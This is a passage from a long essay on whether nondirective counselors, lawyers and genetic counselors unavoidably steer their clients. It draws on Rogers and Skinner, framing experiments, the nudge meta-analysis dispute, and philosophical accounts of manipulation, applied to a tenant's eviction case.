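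It is much less clear that his warmth caused the client to change. Rogers's own theory predicts that insight will increase in successful therapy, whatever the therapist rewards. The client's improvement could also have caused the warmth, since a client who is getting better may speak more clearly, and a clear remark is easier to respond to warmly than a confused one. A better test would compare clients whose therapists responded warmly to different kinds of remark, and see whether each client moved toward what the therapist had favored. A single successful case cannot provide that comparison or show how often such influence occurs in other clients' therapy.

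Even so, Rogers's account of neutral acceptance needed some revision. A therapist may sincerely believe he is accepting everything equally when he is not, and the client can respond only to what the therapist does.

### The argument with Skinner

Ten years before Truax's article, Rogers had defended his method against B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist and best-known advocate of reinforcement. Skinner explained the behavior of people and animals by its consequences in their environment and gave little weight to inner choices. The two debated at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Chicago in September 1956, and *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956).

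Dooley sets out both sides in *Kuhn and Psychology*. Skinner said that everyone controls other people and is controlled by them. He argued that the coercion we condemn and the persuasion we allow differ only in how effective or conspicuous they are, and that we tolerate the weaker methods because they preserve an illusion of choice. He saw no reason to exempt nondirective therapy, because the therapist sees the client for a small part of the week and any control the therapist gives up passes "to forces in other parts of the client's world", such as family or employers.

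Rogers granted much of this. He accepted that behavior, when scientists examine it, is "surely best understood as determined by prior causation". He also admitted that the therapist sets the conditions of therapy with little say from the client, and that up to this point the therapist is exercising external control much as Skinner described. But he said that what followed was different, because the therapist chooses conditions that he expects to make the client more self-directing, so that the client goes on to pursue his own goals.

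Rogers also argued that science can tell us how to reach a goal but cannot choose the goal, so Skinner's plan to use psychology to manage people depended on a choice of values that psychology could not make. He drew another argument from therapy, where he said clients became submissive, defensive and rigid when therapists controlled them, and more open and creative when therapists refused to.

Skinner, who replied last, doubted the evidence. He said that when he saw what looked like free choice, he looked for other reinforcements that might explain it, and he asked how Rogers knew that the client was truly directing himself.

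Dooley thinks the two men were talking past each other, because Skinner would accept only what an outside observer could measure, while Rogers insisted that the experience of choosing was also a fact. That seems right about much of the debate, but Skinner's question about self-direction was partly practical, and recordings could help answer it. Rogers's evidence depended on dividing therapists into those who controlled their clients and those who did not. Truax's tapes made that division doubtful, because Rogers himself would belong in the second group, yet he responded selectively.

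Skinner's argument has a weakness as a criticism of counselors, because if all influence is control, a therapist who listens is doing the same kind of thing as one who gives orders, and the only question left is which produces better results. Ellmann's complaint was narrower. He thought some ways of influencing a client respect the client's autonomy more than others, a distinction Skinner's position doesn't allow.

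In 1973, Rogers recalled that Skinner had sent him a draft before their debate that used the word "choice" several times, and that he had built part of his reply on it. By the time of the debate, Skinner had taken the word out or put it in quotation marks.

### "I don't blame you"

Lawyers inherited Rogers's assumption that a counselor can show understanding without judging. The later textbook by Binder, Bergman and Price gives the example of a client who was left off a promotion list and blames discrimination. According to the textbook, a lawyer judges her reaction by answering "I don't blame you," but not by saying that he can understand how upset she must have felt.

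Ellmann (1991), in *Empathy and Approval*, doubts that clients distinguish empathy from approval. He quotes another textbook, by Robert Bastress and Joseph Harbaugh, which says that understanding a client's feelings implies that the client reacted in a way that is "natural and appropriate". He says it is easy to move from "appropriate" to "right". An unsophisticated client is especially likely to think that her lawyer's respect reflects his opinion of her.

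The same textbook calls the lawyer's respect unconditional, then makes an exception for clients whose means or ends "offend your values". Ellmann points out that this makes the respect conditional. If the lawyer follows that exception, a client who proposes something the lawyer dislikes will notice the warmth drop, even though the lawyer has said nothing against the plan. This is much like what Truax found on Rogers's tapes, except that here the textbook permits it.

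A lawyer can sympathize with a client without approving her plan. If he says "I can understand how upset you must have felt," he approves, at most, of her being upset. He isn't telling her to sue, and she may be just as upset if she decides to look for another job. But if he reflects her anger at the employer each time and lets her worries about money pass, she will reasonably conclude that he thinks she should fight.

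Ellmann answers that lawyers should sometimes approve openly. He imagines a Black woman with a discrimination claim who is unsure whether her white male lawyer shares her values. She may need to hear him say that discrimination is terrible, because that gives her some reason to trust him. He concedes that open approval and empathy serve different purposes and can conflict. Open approval is at least easier for a client to recognize and discount. But a client who has heard her lawyer condemn the employer may find it harder to tell him that she would rather drop the case.

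### What genetic counselors said in 131 consultations

Evidence from one of Rogers's patients cannot show what happens across a whole profession. Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, analyzed transcripts of 131 genetic counseling consultations held by 11 counselors. They counted a statement as directive if it gave advice, expressed a view about the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions, or selectively reinforced them.

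| Type of statement | Average per consultation |
|---|---|
| Advice | 5.8 |
| Evaluation | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement | 1.7 |

That makes about 13 directive statements per consultation, in a profession that considered nondirectiveness essential. None of the 11 counselors described their own style as "not at all" directive, and half of the clients who had a decision to make felt that the counselor had steered them.

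The advice total does not measure pressure on the main decision, because under the researchers' definition, telling a client to phone a relative could count as advice just as much as telling her to have a test. Agreement between the raters was satisfactory but not close to perfect (a kappa of .63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The low count for reinforcement may be an underestimate, because the raters worked from transcripts, which do not show nods or changes in tone.

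The researchers also found no relation among their three measures of directiveness, which were counselors' descriptions of their own style, raters' assessments of the transcripts, and clients' sense of being steered. Clients may have felt pushed by things the raters did not count, such as the order of topics or how long the counselor spent on each. Or people may be poor judges of whether someone has influenced them, as the laboratory dispute had suggested. Either way, a profession cannot rely on reports from its members or their clients to learn whether it is neutral.

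Counselors were more likely to give advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status and to those they judged to be highly concerned. Giving more advice to highly concerned clients may be a kind response to distress. Giving more to poorer clients is worrying, especially given the history of eugenics, because it suggests that they were getting a different service. Counselors with training in counseling made evaluative statements more often than those without it. This suggests that training may not remove the problem, though the trained counselors may have been having fuller conversations about clients' feelings. Consultations with more directive statements were longer and raised more social and emotional issues, but counselors in them followed up on fewer of their clients' concerns.

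Directiveness was not related to clients' anxiety, their satisfaction with the information, or whether the consultation met their expectations. So 13 such statements did not appear to upset people, but the study did not test whether they changed anyone's decision.

### A smaller promise

Michie and colleagues noted that part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed definition of nondirectiveness. Genetic counselors and ethicists have since tried to define it as something counselors can achieve in real conversations.

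*"Respect for Autonomy" in Genetic Counseling* made an early proposal for "dialogical counseling". The counselor still does not prescribe a choice, but she is responsible for making sure the client thinks it through properly, including its moral side. A good decision is then one that fits the client's values and goals after careful discussion. This lets the counselor ask hard questions, but it also brings back the problem of Mr. Gaynor's lawyers, since she may be more likely to doubt that a client has thought enough when she dislikes the client's answer.

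*The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports on a 2003 workshop where the National Society of Genetic Counselors, the profession's American association, discussed nondirectiveness. The workshop did not produce a definition that everyone adopted. For *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, researchers asked Polish clinical geneticists to define the principle, and 31 answered. Twenty-one mentioned giving the patient full and true information, and the same number mentioned having no impact on the patient's decisions. These aims are hard to reconcile, because full information about a serious condition will affect many decisions.

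Eichinger and colleagues quote a more modest definition by the geneticist Angus Clarke, in which nondirective counseling aims to support patients in reaching their own decisions, not to guide them to an outcome that the counselor or the genetics service has chosen in advance. A counselor can give advice and still meet this standard, so most of what Michie and colleagues counted would not automatically violate it. The definition also keeps the requirement that mattered most after eugenics, that the service must not have a result in mind for the family.

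In Britain, patients increasingly get genetic counseling outside genetics clinics, according to *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations*. Staff in other specialties are more used to shared decision-making, in which they guide patients toward a choice that fits the patient's values. Midwives and obstetricians have reported slipping away from nondirectiveness, partly because patients ask them for more direction.

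Doheny and colleagues reported that nondirectiveness was still part of counselors' training in 2026, although the profession had been moving away from it. Perhaps counselors still learn the word but mean less by it than earlier counselors did.

Clarke's definition judges counselors by their aims, so it can miss a counselor who steers someone unintentionally. Mrs. Jones's two lawyers could both have met it, even though she came away from them with opposite decisions.

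## How much do wording, order and the set of options change what people choose?

Nondirective counselors can steer people without meaning to, and how much this matters depends on how many people choose differently as a result. If how a lawyer describes a trial changes the decision of one client in a hundred, the manipulation critique is true but minor. If it changes seventeen in a hundred, the lawyer's wording decides many cases. Hundreds of experiments bear on the size of such effects, although most were done outside counseling.

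### The lung cancer experiment

The best-known evidence on wording comes from medicine. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years.

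Some people read how many patients survive. Of 100 who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other people read the same outcomes as deaths. Of 100 who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 by one year and 66 by five years. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment, 23 die by one year and 78 by five years.

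Macchi and Zulato (2021) report in *Numbers do not add up!* that 75 percent of participants chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 58 percent after reading the death figures. The wording affected all three groups, including the physicians. McNeil and colleagues thought that the gap between no deaths and ten deaths feels larger than the gap between 100 survivors and 90, so the death figures draw attention to the main drawback of surgery.

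More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave average life expectancy instead of the percentages of patients alive or dead. A doctor who never reveals a preference still has to pick one of these formats or take the time to go through several.

### Deaths that add up to 108

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the death figures. The 32 people who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during treatment, but a reader can easily take them as 32 more. Adding up the surgical deaths this way gives 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 out of 100 patients. The survival figures are less likely to cause this mistake, because readers have no reason to add survivors together.

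They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan. Surgery was chosen by 81.3 percent of those given the survival figures and 20.0 percent of those given the death figures, a much bigger gap than in 1982. The wording affected students of medicine and statistics too. Several participants said something was wrong with the math.

They then tested a small wording change on 180 other students. Among the half who read the old wording, 64.4 percent chose surgery when given the survival figures and 22.2 percent when given the death figures. The other half read a version that listed 10 deaths during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Of these, 73.3 percent chose surgery with the survival figures and 71.1 percent with the death figures, so the framing effect almost disappeared.

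A third experiment, with 430 people online, used only the death figures. With the old wording, 17.0 percent chose surgery, compared with 68.5 percent with the clearer wording. About half of those who read the old wording said the numbers were wrong. Many who chose radiation after reading it said they did so because radiation gave better long-term results, which is false.

This explains the Milan results well. I am less sure that it explains all of the 1982 result. The gap was 61 points in Milan and only 17 in 1982, so the Milan students may have misread the figures far more often. Two earlier teams had also listed the deaths separately for each period, and only one found that the framing effect went away.

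A counselor can correct a misunderstanding. The doctor can ask how many of the hundred patients will be alive after five years, and explain again if the answer is wrong. But the doctor has to think of asking, and every number in the old version was accurate. A conscientious doctor could have read it to patients for years without noticing that they were choosing based on impossible totals.

### One settlement offer in two frames

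In the more famous framing effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found, people tend to take a sure thing when a choice is about possible gains and to gamble when it is about possible losses. In the lung cancer result, the positive wording instead made the riskier treatment more popular, so a counselor cannot rely on a single rule to predict how a description will affect a client's choice.

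The gain-and-loss pattern applies easily to a lawsuit. Take the woman who slipped on the shop's wet floor, with her $40,000 offer and her six in ten chance of $100,000 at trial, and suppose the injury has cost her $100,000 in bills and lost wages. Her lawyer could describe the choice in two ways:

- **As a gain.** She can have $40,000 for certain, or a six in ten chance of $100,000.
- **As a loss.** If she settles, she will certainly be $60,000 out of pocket. If she sues, there is a six in ten chance that she will lose nothing and a four in ten chance that she will be out the whole $100,000.

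She ends up with the same money under both descriptions. On average a trial would bring her $60,000, ignoring legal costs, so a client who cared only about the average would sue.

Most people don't feel the second $50,000 as strongly as the first. A simple way to represent this is to say that the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the amount, in thousands of dollars. The sums then come out as follows:

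| Description | Settle | Sue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | √40 = 6.3 | 0.6 × √100 = 6.0 |
| Loss | −√60 = −7.7 | 0.4 × −√100 = −4.0 |

If she thinks in terms of gains, settling feels slightly better, and the lowest offer she would accept is $36,000. That minimum rises to $84,000 if she thinks in terms of losses, because suing then feels much better.

The square root probably exaggerates the effect. A gentler curve, with an exponent of 0.88 instead of 0.5, moves the two limits to about $56,000 and $65,000, and she turns down $40,000 however the lawyer describes it. So framing can change her decision only when the offer falls between the two limits, and the gap between them depends on how quickly each extra dollar comes to matter less to her as the sums grow. She may also have her own starting point. If she has the hospital bills in front of her, she may think of herself as $100,000 down whatever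 the lawyer says.

Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, tested how framing affects people's decisions to accept a settlement offer. Their nine laboratory experiments, with nearly 450 subjects in total, also covered the desire for a fair result and the tendency to think less of an offer because the other side made it. They concluded that these factors can affect whether people settle, even when they don't change what the offer is worth.

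That comes to about 50 people per experiment. If an experiment compared two descriptions and asked for a yes or no, about 25 people read each description, and a difference as large as McNeil's 17 points would usually not have been statistically significant. Experiments this small can show that an effect exists, but when they do, their estimates of its size tend to be too large.

*Psychology, Economics, and Settlement*, a later paper by the same two researchers, suggests that lawyers may judge settlement offers more by their monetary value than non-lawyers do. This fits the idea that expertise protects people from framing, but expertise didn't protect the physicians in 1982 or the statistics students in Milan. If lawyers really are less sensitive to framing, a lawyer who hears "$40,000 for certain" and "$60,000 out of pocket" as the same offer may not worry about which one he says to a client,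 even if the wording affects the client's choice.

### Defaults, missing options and order

Researchers study the other kinds of steering mostly as choice architecture, the way a decision is laid out for the person making it. A nudge is a change to this layout that is meant to influence people without removing any option or changing its price.

The strongest nudges are defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Researchers usually measure the effects of nudges by d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individuals vary. Experiments on defaults average about d = 0.68, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three-quarters. Some of these experiments found no effect, though, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose the option.

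*Are behavioral economics interventions effective in increasing colorectal cancer screening uptake* reviews attempts to get more people screened for bowel cancer. In the most successful attempt, patients who had to opt out of a home test had 3.86 times the odds of completing it compared with patients who had to opt in. According to the review, the effects of nudges can also fade. For example, automatic enrollment in a pension plan had only a small effect on how much employees saved over their first four years in the job.

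*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* reports that defaults work about as well in the field as in the laboratory, which is unusual for a psychological effect. Lawyers' clients rarely face a form with a box already ticked, but something always happens if they do nothing. Fisher loses his land, for example, or an insurer's offer expires. A lawyer who says "I'll file the papers on Friday unless I hear from you" has also created a default, perhaps only to save time.

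Defaults also have a stronger effect when people take them as a recommendation from whoever set them. This is close to Binder and Price's worry that clients guess their lawyer's opinion and follow it, though here the lawyer has expressed an opinion, or seemed to, by choosing the default for Friday.

Making an option easier to choose also matters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis of healthy eating in which putting healthy food within easier reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. For a client, the easier option may be the one that doesn't require taking a day off work and gathering old receipts.

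We hardly need an experiment to show that leaving out an option, such as mediation, can change what clients choose. The size of the effect depends on how many clients would have wanted that option, which will vary from case to case.

There is much less evidence on order. The main meta-analysis of nudges has categories for the information people get, the structure of the decision and the assistance they receive, but none for order. So the case of Mrs. Jones, who changed her mind after her second lawyer left the drawbacks of a trial until last, is still mostly an anecdote.

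### The argument over the average

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two-thirds.

They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for experiments with positive results to be published more often. If twenty teams test a useless nudge and only the one that gets a positive result by chance publishes, readers will see one success and no failures. Statisticians look for signs of missing studies, such as small experiments that report suspiciously large effects, and estimate what the average effect would be if every experiment had been published.

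Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied such a correction to the same data:

| Type of change | Average before correction (d) | Average after correction (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information about the options | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure of the decision, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |

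The information category is the closest to a counselor's wording, and there was strong evidence against an average effect there. The evidence on structure was inconclusive, and the true average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions.

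Later work has not settled the dispute. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, describe a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29, and another, which targets the inflated results of small studies, gave 0.004. According to the synthesis, the second kind of correction can overcorrect.

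Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the critics' corrected averages, which are near zero, depend on assuming that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 percent of the published effects are positive, a curve centered near zero would mean that a great many negative results went unpublished. But the published results would look the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot, nearly all in the intended direction.

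Its own estimate is d = 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. I don't think this number helps much in predicting what a new nudge will do, because it uses only the positive results. The point about the bell curve is stronger.

Other evidence suggests that many of the published effects are real. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) analyzed only the 261 experiments with statistically significant results, to avoid bias from unreported failures. Of these, 202 passed a test in which at most about 10 percent of passing results should be flukes.

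*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) examines p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes significant. It estimates that publication bias alone would have raised the average published effect to 0.96 and that p-hacking lowered it to 0.53, a 54 percent reduction in bias. This is presumably because p-hacking allowed some small effects to be published alongside those that were large by chance. The estimates imply a true average effect of about 0.17.

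Most of this argument is about whether nudges move people in the direction their designers want. The critique of nondirective counseling depends instead on how much wording and layout change choices in any direction. If a lawyer's wording makes clients less likely to settle, he has steered them even if he expected the opposite. An average effect near zero could mean that layout and wording hardly matter, or that they have large effects in both directions that cancel out.

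Both teams of critics thought the effects varied considerably. Szaszi and colleagues write that even if publication bias is severe and the average effect is only 0.08, individual effects would range widely, from about 1.00 below that average to 1.00 above it. They add that publication bias may account for much of this spread. The methodology blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different experiments gives a meaningless number, with or without a correction for publication bias.

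Replication Index describes the largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, as misleading. It comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished the dish and so had identical scores, which made the standard deviation tiny and d huge. For calories eaten over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. People did eat more, but the original figure wrongly suggests that portion size almost completely determines how much diners eat.

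### Letters to 23 million people

Another way to avoid publication bias is to look at a group of experiments that includes the failures. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 randomized trials, with 23 million people, run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

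DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication in the journals, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. Data Colada thinks this comparison also averages things that don't belong together.

An effect of 1.4 points, or one or two people in a hundred, is weak evidence that the manipulation critique is minor, because the government trials mostly tested letters and reminders, such as a postcard asking residents to fix up their homes to meet city code. The researchers left out default changes, which appeared in only one trial. Residents may overlook a postcard in the rest of their mail, whereas a client has come to the lawyer's office to hear about the decision and will probably listen for an hour.

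One kind of message from these campaigns does resemble something said in counseling. Health agencies often tell people what most others do, much as a lawyer might tell a client that most people in her position settle. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of such health messages and found a small effect, which disappeared after correction for publication bias. The lawyer's remark may therefore do less than critics of neutral lawyers would expect, though it also gives the client some information about her own chances, which a poster about other people's exercise habits does not.

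### What carries over to a counseling session

Subjects in these experiments usually read one description, alone, and answered. None of the experiments followed real clients through sessions that differed only in wording or order. A client can ask questions, take time to decide and talk to family, and over an hour the lawyer will probably describe the trial in more than one way, which should weaken the effect of any single phrase. But several influences may also push in the same direction during that hour, and they come from someone the client trusts and has hired to understand the matter better than she does.

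Clients who know what they want are harder to influence. Conti and colleagues report that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. This fits Mr. Gaynor, who refused five times to move, no matter how his lawyers returned to the subject. Someone torn between two acceptable options is probably easier to influence, and many people go to a counselor because they are torn.

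The effect of framing may also depend on how the client reasons. Researchers asked 40 older and 40 younger adults to think aloud about the lung cancer choice. Some reasoned from the figures and others from experience, such as a relative's illness, and only those who reasoned from the figures showed a framing effect. If that holds for legal decisions, Binder and Price's method of listing and weighing consequences could make clients more sensitive to how the lawyer describes those consequences. But the sample was small, and the figures in the scenario may have confused people in the way Macchi and Zulato found.

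It is less clear whether high stakes protect people from these effects. Lung cancer is a serious illness, but McNeil's subjects were only imagining they had it. A real patient would presumably think harder. That would help someone who had added up the deaths wrongly, if it led her to check the total, but it would not help the woman with the injured back decide whether to count from zero or from the $100,000 she has lost.

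Conti and colleagues also point out that nudges have had larger average effects on food and environmental choices, which people mostly make once, than on health habits, which they have to keep up. The difference was not statistically reliable. If it is real, a settlement belongs with the food and environmental choices, because the client signs once and usually cannot change her mind.

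## When does influence that cannot be avoided count as manipulation?

A lawyer cannot lay out a choice without some risk of influencing the client's decision, which makes the word "manipulation" hard to apply. If all such influence is manipulation, every counselor manipulates every client, and the term no longer distinguishes careful lawyers from crooked ones. But if unavoidable influence never counts, much of Ellmann's case against neutral lawyers fails, because they cannot be blamed for what they could not help.

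Critics of neutral counseling therefore need a definition of manipulation that includes some influence and excludes the rest. Several exist, and they differ on which influence counts. Mr. Gaynor, the brain-injured tenant in Boston, is a good test case because his lawyers pushed him for decent reasons and one of them later asked whether they had gone too far.

### How Mr. Gaynor came to say yes

Mr. Gaynor had already refused to move five times when the housing authority began its hearings in December 1997. Two neighbors gave clear testimony against him, and his lawyers were not confident of winning in court. Over the next two months, they met with him repeatedly and would not accept his initial statement that he wanted to stay.

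He said the apartment was meant for him, and they answered that he could live independently in a new one too. He said he wanted to be near his friends, and they said he still would be and that he had a good chance of losing. He said he would win. They asked if he wanted to be homeless, and he said he didn't care. They kept each meeting going for as long as they thought he might change his mind.

In March the authority found an apartment a mile or two away. He went to see it and disliked it, partly because he thought too many of the residents were disabled. Then some of his friends telephoned the lawyers. With his permission the lawyers discussed the case with them, and encouraged them to talk to him, knowing they would tell him to move. Later that week, at the end of a ninety-minute meeting, he agreed to move.

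Spiegel writes that the lawyers sensed they had "worn him down" but took his answer as authorization to negotiate. When they brought him the settlement, he balked. They reminded him that he had already agreed, and he signed. Two weeks later he withdrew his agreement. The authority said it would proceed with the eviction but never did, and about two years later he was still in his apartment.

Three of the tactics trouble Spiegel most. The lawyers constantly stressed the danger of losing, told the client his chances were below even, and tended to end meetings on that subject. They played down his feeling that moving would be a victory for Mr. Bridges, the neighbor he had been fighting with. They also kept pressing him after he said no.

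### Threats and lies

Ellmann defined coercion as changing someone's behavior by threatening to bring about consequences the person does not want. The standard example is a lawyer who says he will quit unless the client settles. Mr. Gaynor's lawyers made no such threat. They warned him about something the housing authority might do, much as a lawyer might warn a client that the deadline for filing a lawsuit is near, and Ellmann did not regard that kind of warning as coercion. Spiegel concedes, however, that after enough meetings such warnings begin to resemble locking a man in a room until he agrees.

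Ellmann's article gives lying, distorting and withholding information as clear cases of manipulation, but it doesn't draw a sharp boundary. The lawyers did not lie to Mr. Gaynor; they told him what they really thought of his chances. They may have been wrong. A colleague suggested to Spiegel that Mr. Gaynor had understood better than his lawyers how little the authority wanted to evict a man with a brain injury. But an honest misjudgment of the odds is, as Spiegel says, a failure of competence, and it doesn't trick anyone.

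Distortion is harder to judge, because a doctor who keeps returning to a tiny risk can distort a patient's decision without saying anything false. Whether the lawyers did this depends on Mr. Gaynor's state of mind. If he could not take in bad news, ending every meeting on the risk helped correct his picture of the case, and the lawyers had heard that his injury made repetition necessary. If he understood and accepted the risk, or simply did not want to hear about it, the same emphasis gave it more weight than he thought it deserved. Spiegel admits he cannot settle this without first deciding how competent his client was.

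The same problem will come up with any client. A critic who says that a lawyer distorted the choice needs some idea of what an undistorted description would have been. According to the objection from inevitability, no such description exists.

### Everything between reasons and threats

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, tried to divide the whole range of influence into three kinds. Persuasion works by reason and argument. Coercion works by a credible and severe threat that the person cannot resist. Manipulation is any other deliberate influence that succeeds by changing a person's options or how the person sees them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes the book as one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation.

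Mr. Gaynor's lawyers easily fit the residual category. They wanted a particular result, and some of what they did, such as ending on the risk and holding yet another meeting, was not argument. But the category also includes many people whom nobody would accuse of wrongdoing. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, gives the examples of a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a man who flatters his partner to cheer her up after a hard day. She would drop the label "manipulation" because people hear it as a condemnation, and would talk instead about influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as framing and defaults do, or that works against it, as social pressure and fear do.

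Faden and Beauchamp saw part of the problem. They thought manipulation takes away a person's autonomy only when the person cannot "reasonably easily" resist it or when it damages the person's understanding of the choice. Their definition of manipulation is very broad, so whether a case takes away autonomy depends mostly on whether the person can resist.

### Could he have resisted?

Mr. Gaynor held out for months, gave in at the end of a ninety-minute meeting, and changed his mind once he was away from his lawyers. Whether he could resist their influence depends on the period considered. If the whole period counts, he could resist, because he did, and the influence failed. It was then not manipulation under the residual definition, which requires success. Spiegel leans toward the view that considers only the meeting, in which he could not resist, and treats the later change of mind as the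 best evidence that the lawyers had worn their client down rather than convinced him.

Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, argues that more facts would not settle whether a person who gave in to pressure could have resisted it. Because the person did not resist, we have to decide how much pressure someone in that position ought to be able to withstand, which is a moral judgment. His example is a clinic that will go on treating a woman with HIV only if she agrees not to have children. Someone who thinks she could go without the care and avoid disaster may call the condition resistible, while someone who thinks nobody should have to bargain over having children will be inclined to say she could not resist it.

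Blumenthal-Barby has a different objection, which matters more for neutral counselors. How easily someone can resist an influence measures how much pressure it exerts, but much influence involves no pressure. A patient who chooses surgery because the doctor quoted the survival rate does not notice that there was anything to resist.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing in 2019 about online platforms, define manipulation mainly as covert influence on someone's decision. In their full account, the manipulator also acts on purpose and exploits a weakness in how that person decides.

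This gives an odd result in Mr. Gaynor's case. He knew exactly what his lawyers wanted because, as Spiegel says, they repeated it so often. Their refusal to take no for an answer, which Spiegel considers the least justified of the three tactics, was therefore not hidden and would not be manipulation. Their stress on the risk of losing, which Spiegel considers the most justified, is more likely to count as manipulation, because Mr. Gaynor could hear the warnings but may well not have noticed that the meetings tended to end on them. He may also not have known that his lawyers had encouraged the friends who advised him to move.

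The more likely explanation is that influencing people without their noticing and wearing them down are separate concerns, and that hiddenness is a test only for the first. It is also possible that Spiegel ranked the tactics wrongly.

Blumenthal-Barby treats awareness as important but not decisive. She also asks whether an option has become much harder to choose, and whether the person would object on learning how the influence worked. She considers a doctor who quotes survival rates to get a patient to consent to surgery. The patient will probably object if she hears that the doctor chose those words to make her more likely to agree. She may well approve if she hears that the doctor did not want to frighten her and thought surgery suited her values. Both descriptions could be true of the same doctor, so her reaction may depend on which one she hears. Blumenthal-Barby acknowledges this difficulty,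 attributes it to the theory of autonomy she is using, and suggests asking whether the patient is satisfied overall with how she reached her decision.

Mr. Gaynor's own verdict is easier to guess, since he repudiated the agreement.

### Why control does not separate manipulation from persuasion

Many writers say that manipulation controls people, whereas persuasion leaves them to make up their own minds. Spiegel agrees that control matters most from the client's side, but he does not think it can distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

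Spiegel argues that wanting to change a client's mind can't be what makes a lawyer manipulative, because a lawyer who persuades wants the same thing. Nor is manipulation necessarily more effective, since a client who discovers it is likely to resist. Spiegel also finds it artificial to say, as some writers do, that persuasion appeals to reason and manipulation to emotion. People often have good emotional reasons for what they do, and a clever argument can seduce a person as well as flattery can.

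The remaining reply is that clients can resist persuasion but not manipulation. Spiegel answers that, unless there is deceit, they can resist both about equally well. Deceit does make resistance harder, since the client doesn't know what is happening, but it is easy to condemn as deceit without first measuring control.

He concludes that the labels do not help much and that it is better to look at particular tactics. He is right that the amount of control does not separate manipulation from other influence, since a good argument for settling may move a client far more than a sly one. But something else might separate them, and his own discussion of the case suggests what.

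### Caring whether the client sees the reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks carelessness distinguishes manipulators. They want another person to do something, and they choose their method without caring whether it helps that person see reasons for doing it. He denies that manipulation has to be hidden.

Telling Mr. Gaynor that he would probably lose gave him an important reason to move, but calling yet another meeting gave him none. Spiegel calls the meeting the "one tactic that was not directed at providing 'useful' information", and for this reason thinks it came closest to unwarranted pressure. Klenk's test would lead to the same conclusion, though Spiegel doesn't use Klenk's vocabulary.

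The lawyers' treatment of Mr. Bridges is a mixed case. They pointed out that Mr. Gaynor would still have a home from the same housing authority, so moving would not mean he had lost. This was an argument, and a good lawyer should tell a client about another way to get what he wants. But they paid little attention to his own reasons. The apartment and the quarrel had a symbolic value for him that the argument did not address, and Spiegel suspects that the lawyers sometimes seemed dismissive.

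Spiegel adds in a footnote that once Mr. Gaynor had agreed to move, they reminded him of his reasons for staying and asked whether he was still willing. A lawyer who cared about a client's reasons would do that. But when Mr. Gaynor hesitated over the written agreement, they reminded him that he had already said yes, which gave him no information about whether moving was a good idea.

Klenk's test still depends on people judging their own motives fairly. Spiegel acknowledges that the lawyers would have dropped their doubts about Mr. Gaynor's competence if he had chosen what they saw as the safe option. They had independent evidence of his injury and plainly cared about him, but they examined his reasons for staying far more severely than they would have examined reasons for leaving. A person can do this while sincerely believing that they only want the client to think clearly.

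### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

Faden and Beauchamp held that only a person acting on purpose can take away someone's autonomy. Bloche shows why they needed this rule. Suppose a cancer patient learns, accurately, that only a disfiguring operation can improve her chance of survival. The threat is credible and she may find it irresistible. If a threat from circumstances counted as coercion, she could not validly consent to the operation, and neither could most seriously ill people. Requiring an agent with a purpose keeps consent possible and directs attention to how doctors behave, which reformers hoped to change.

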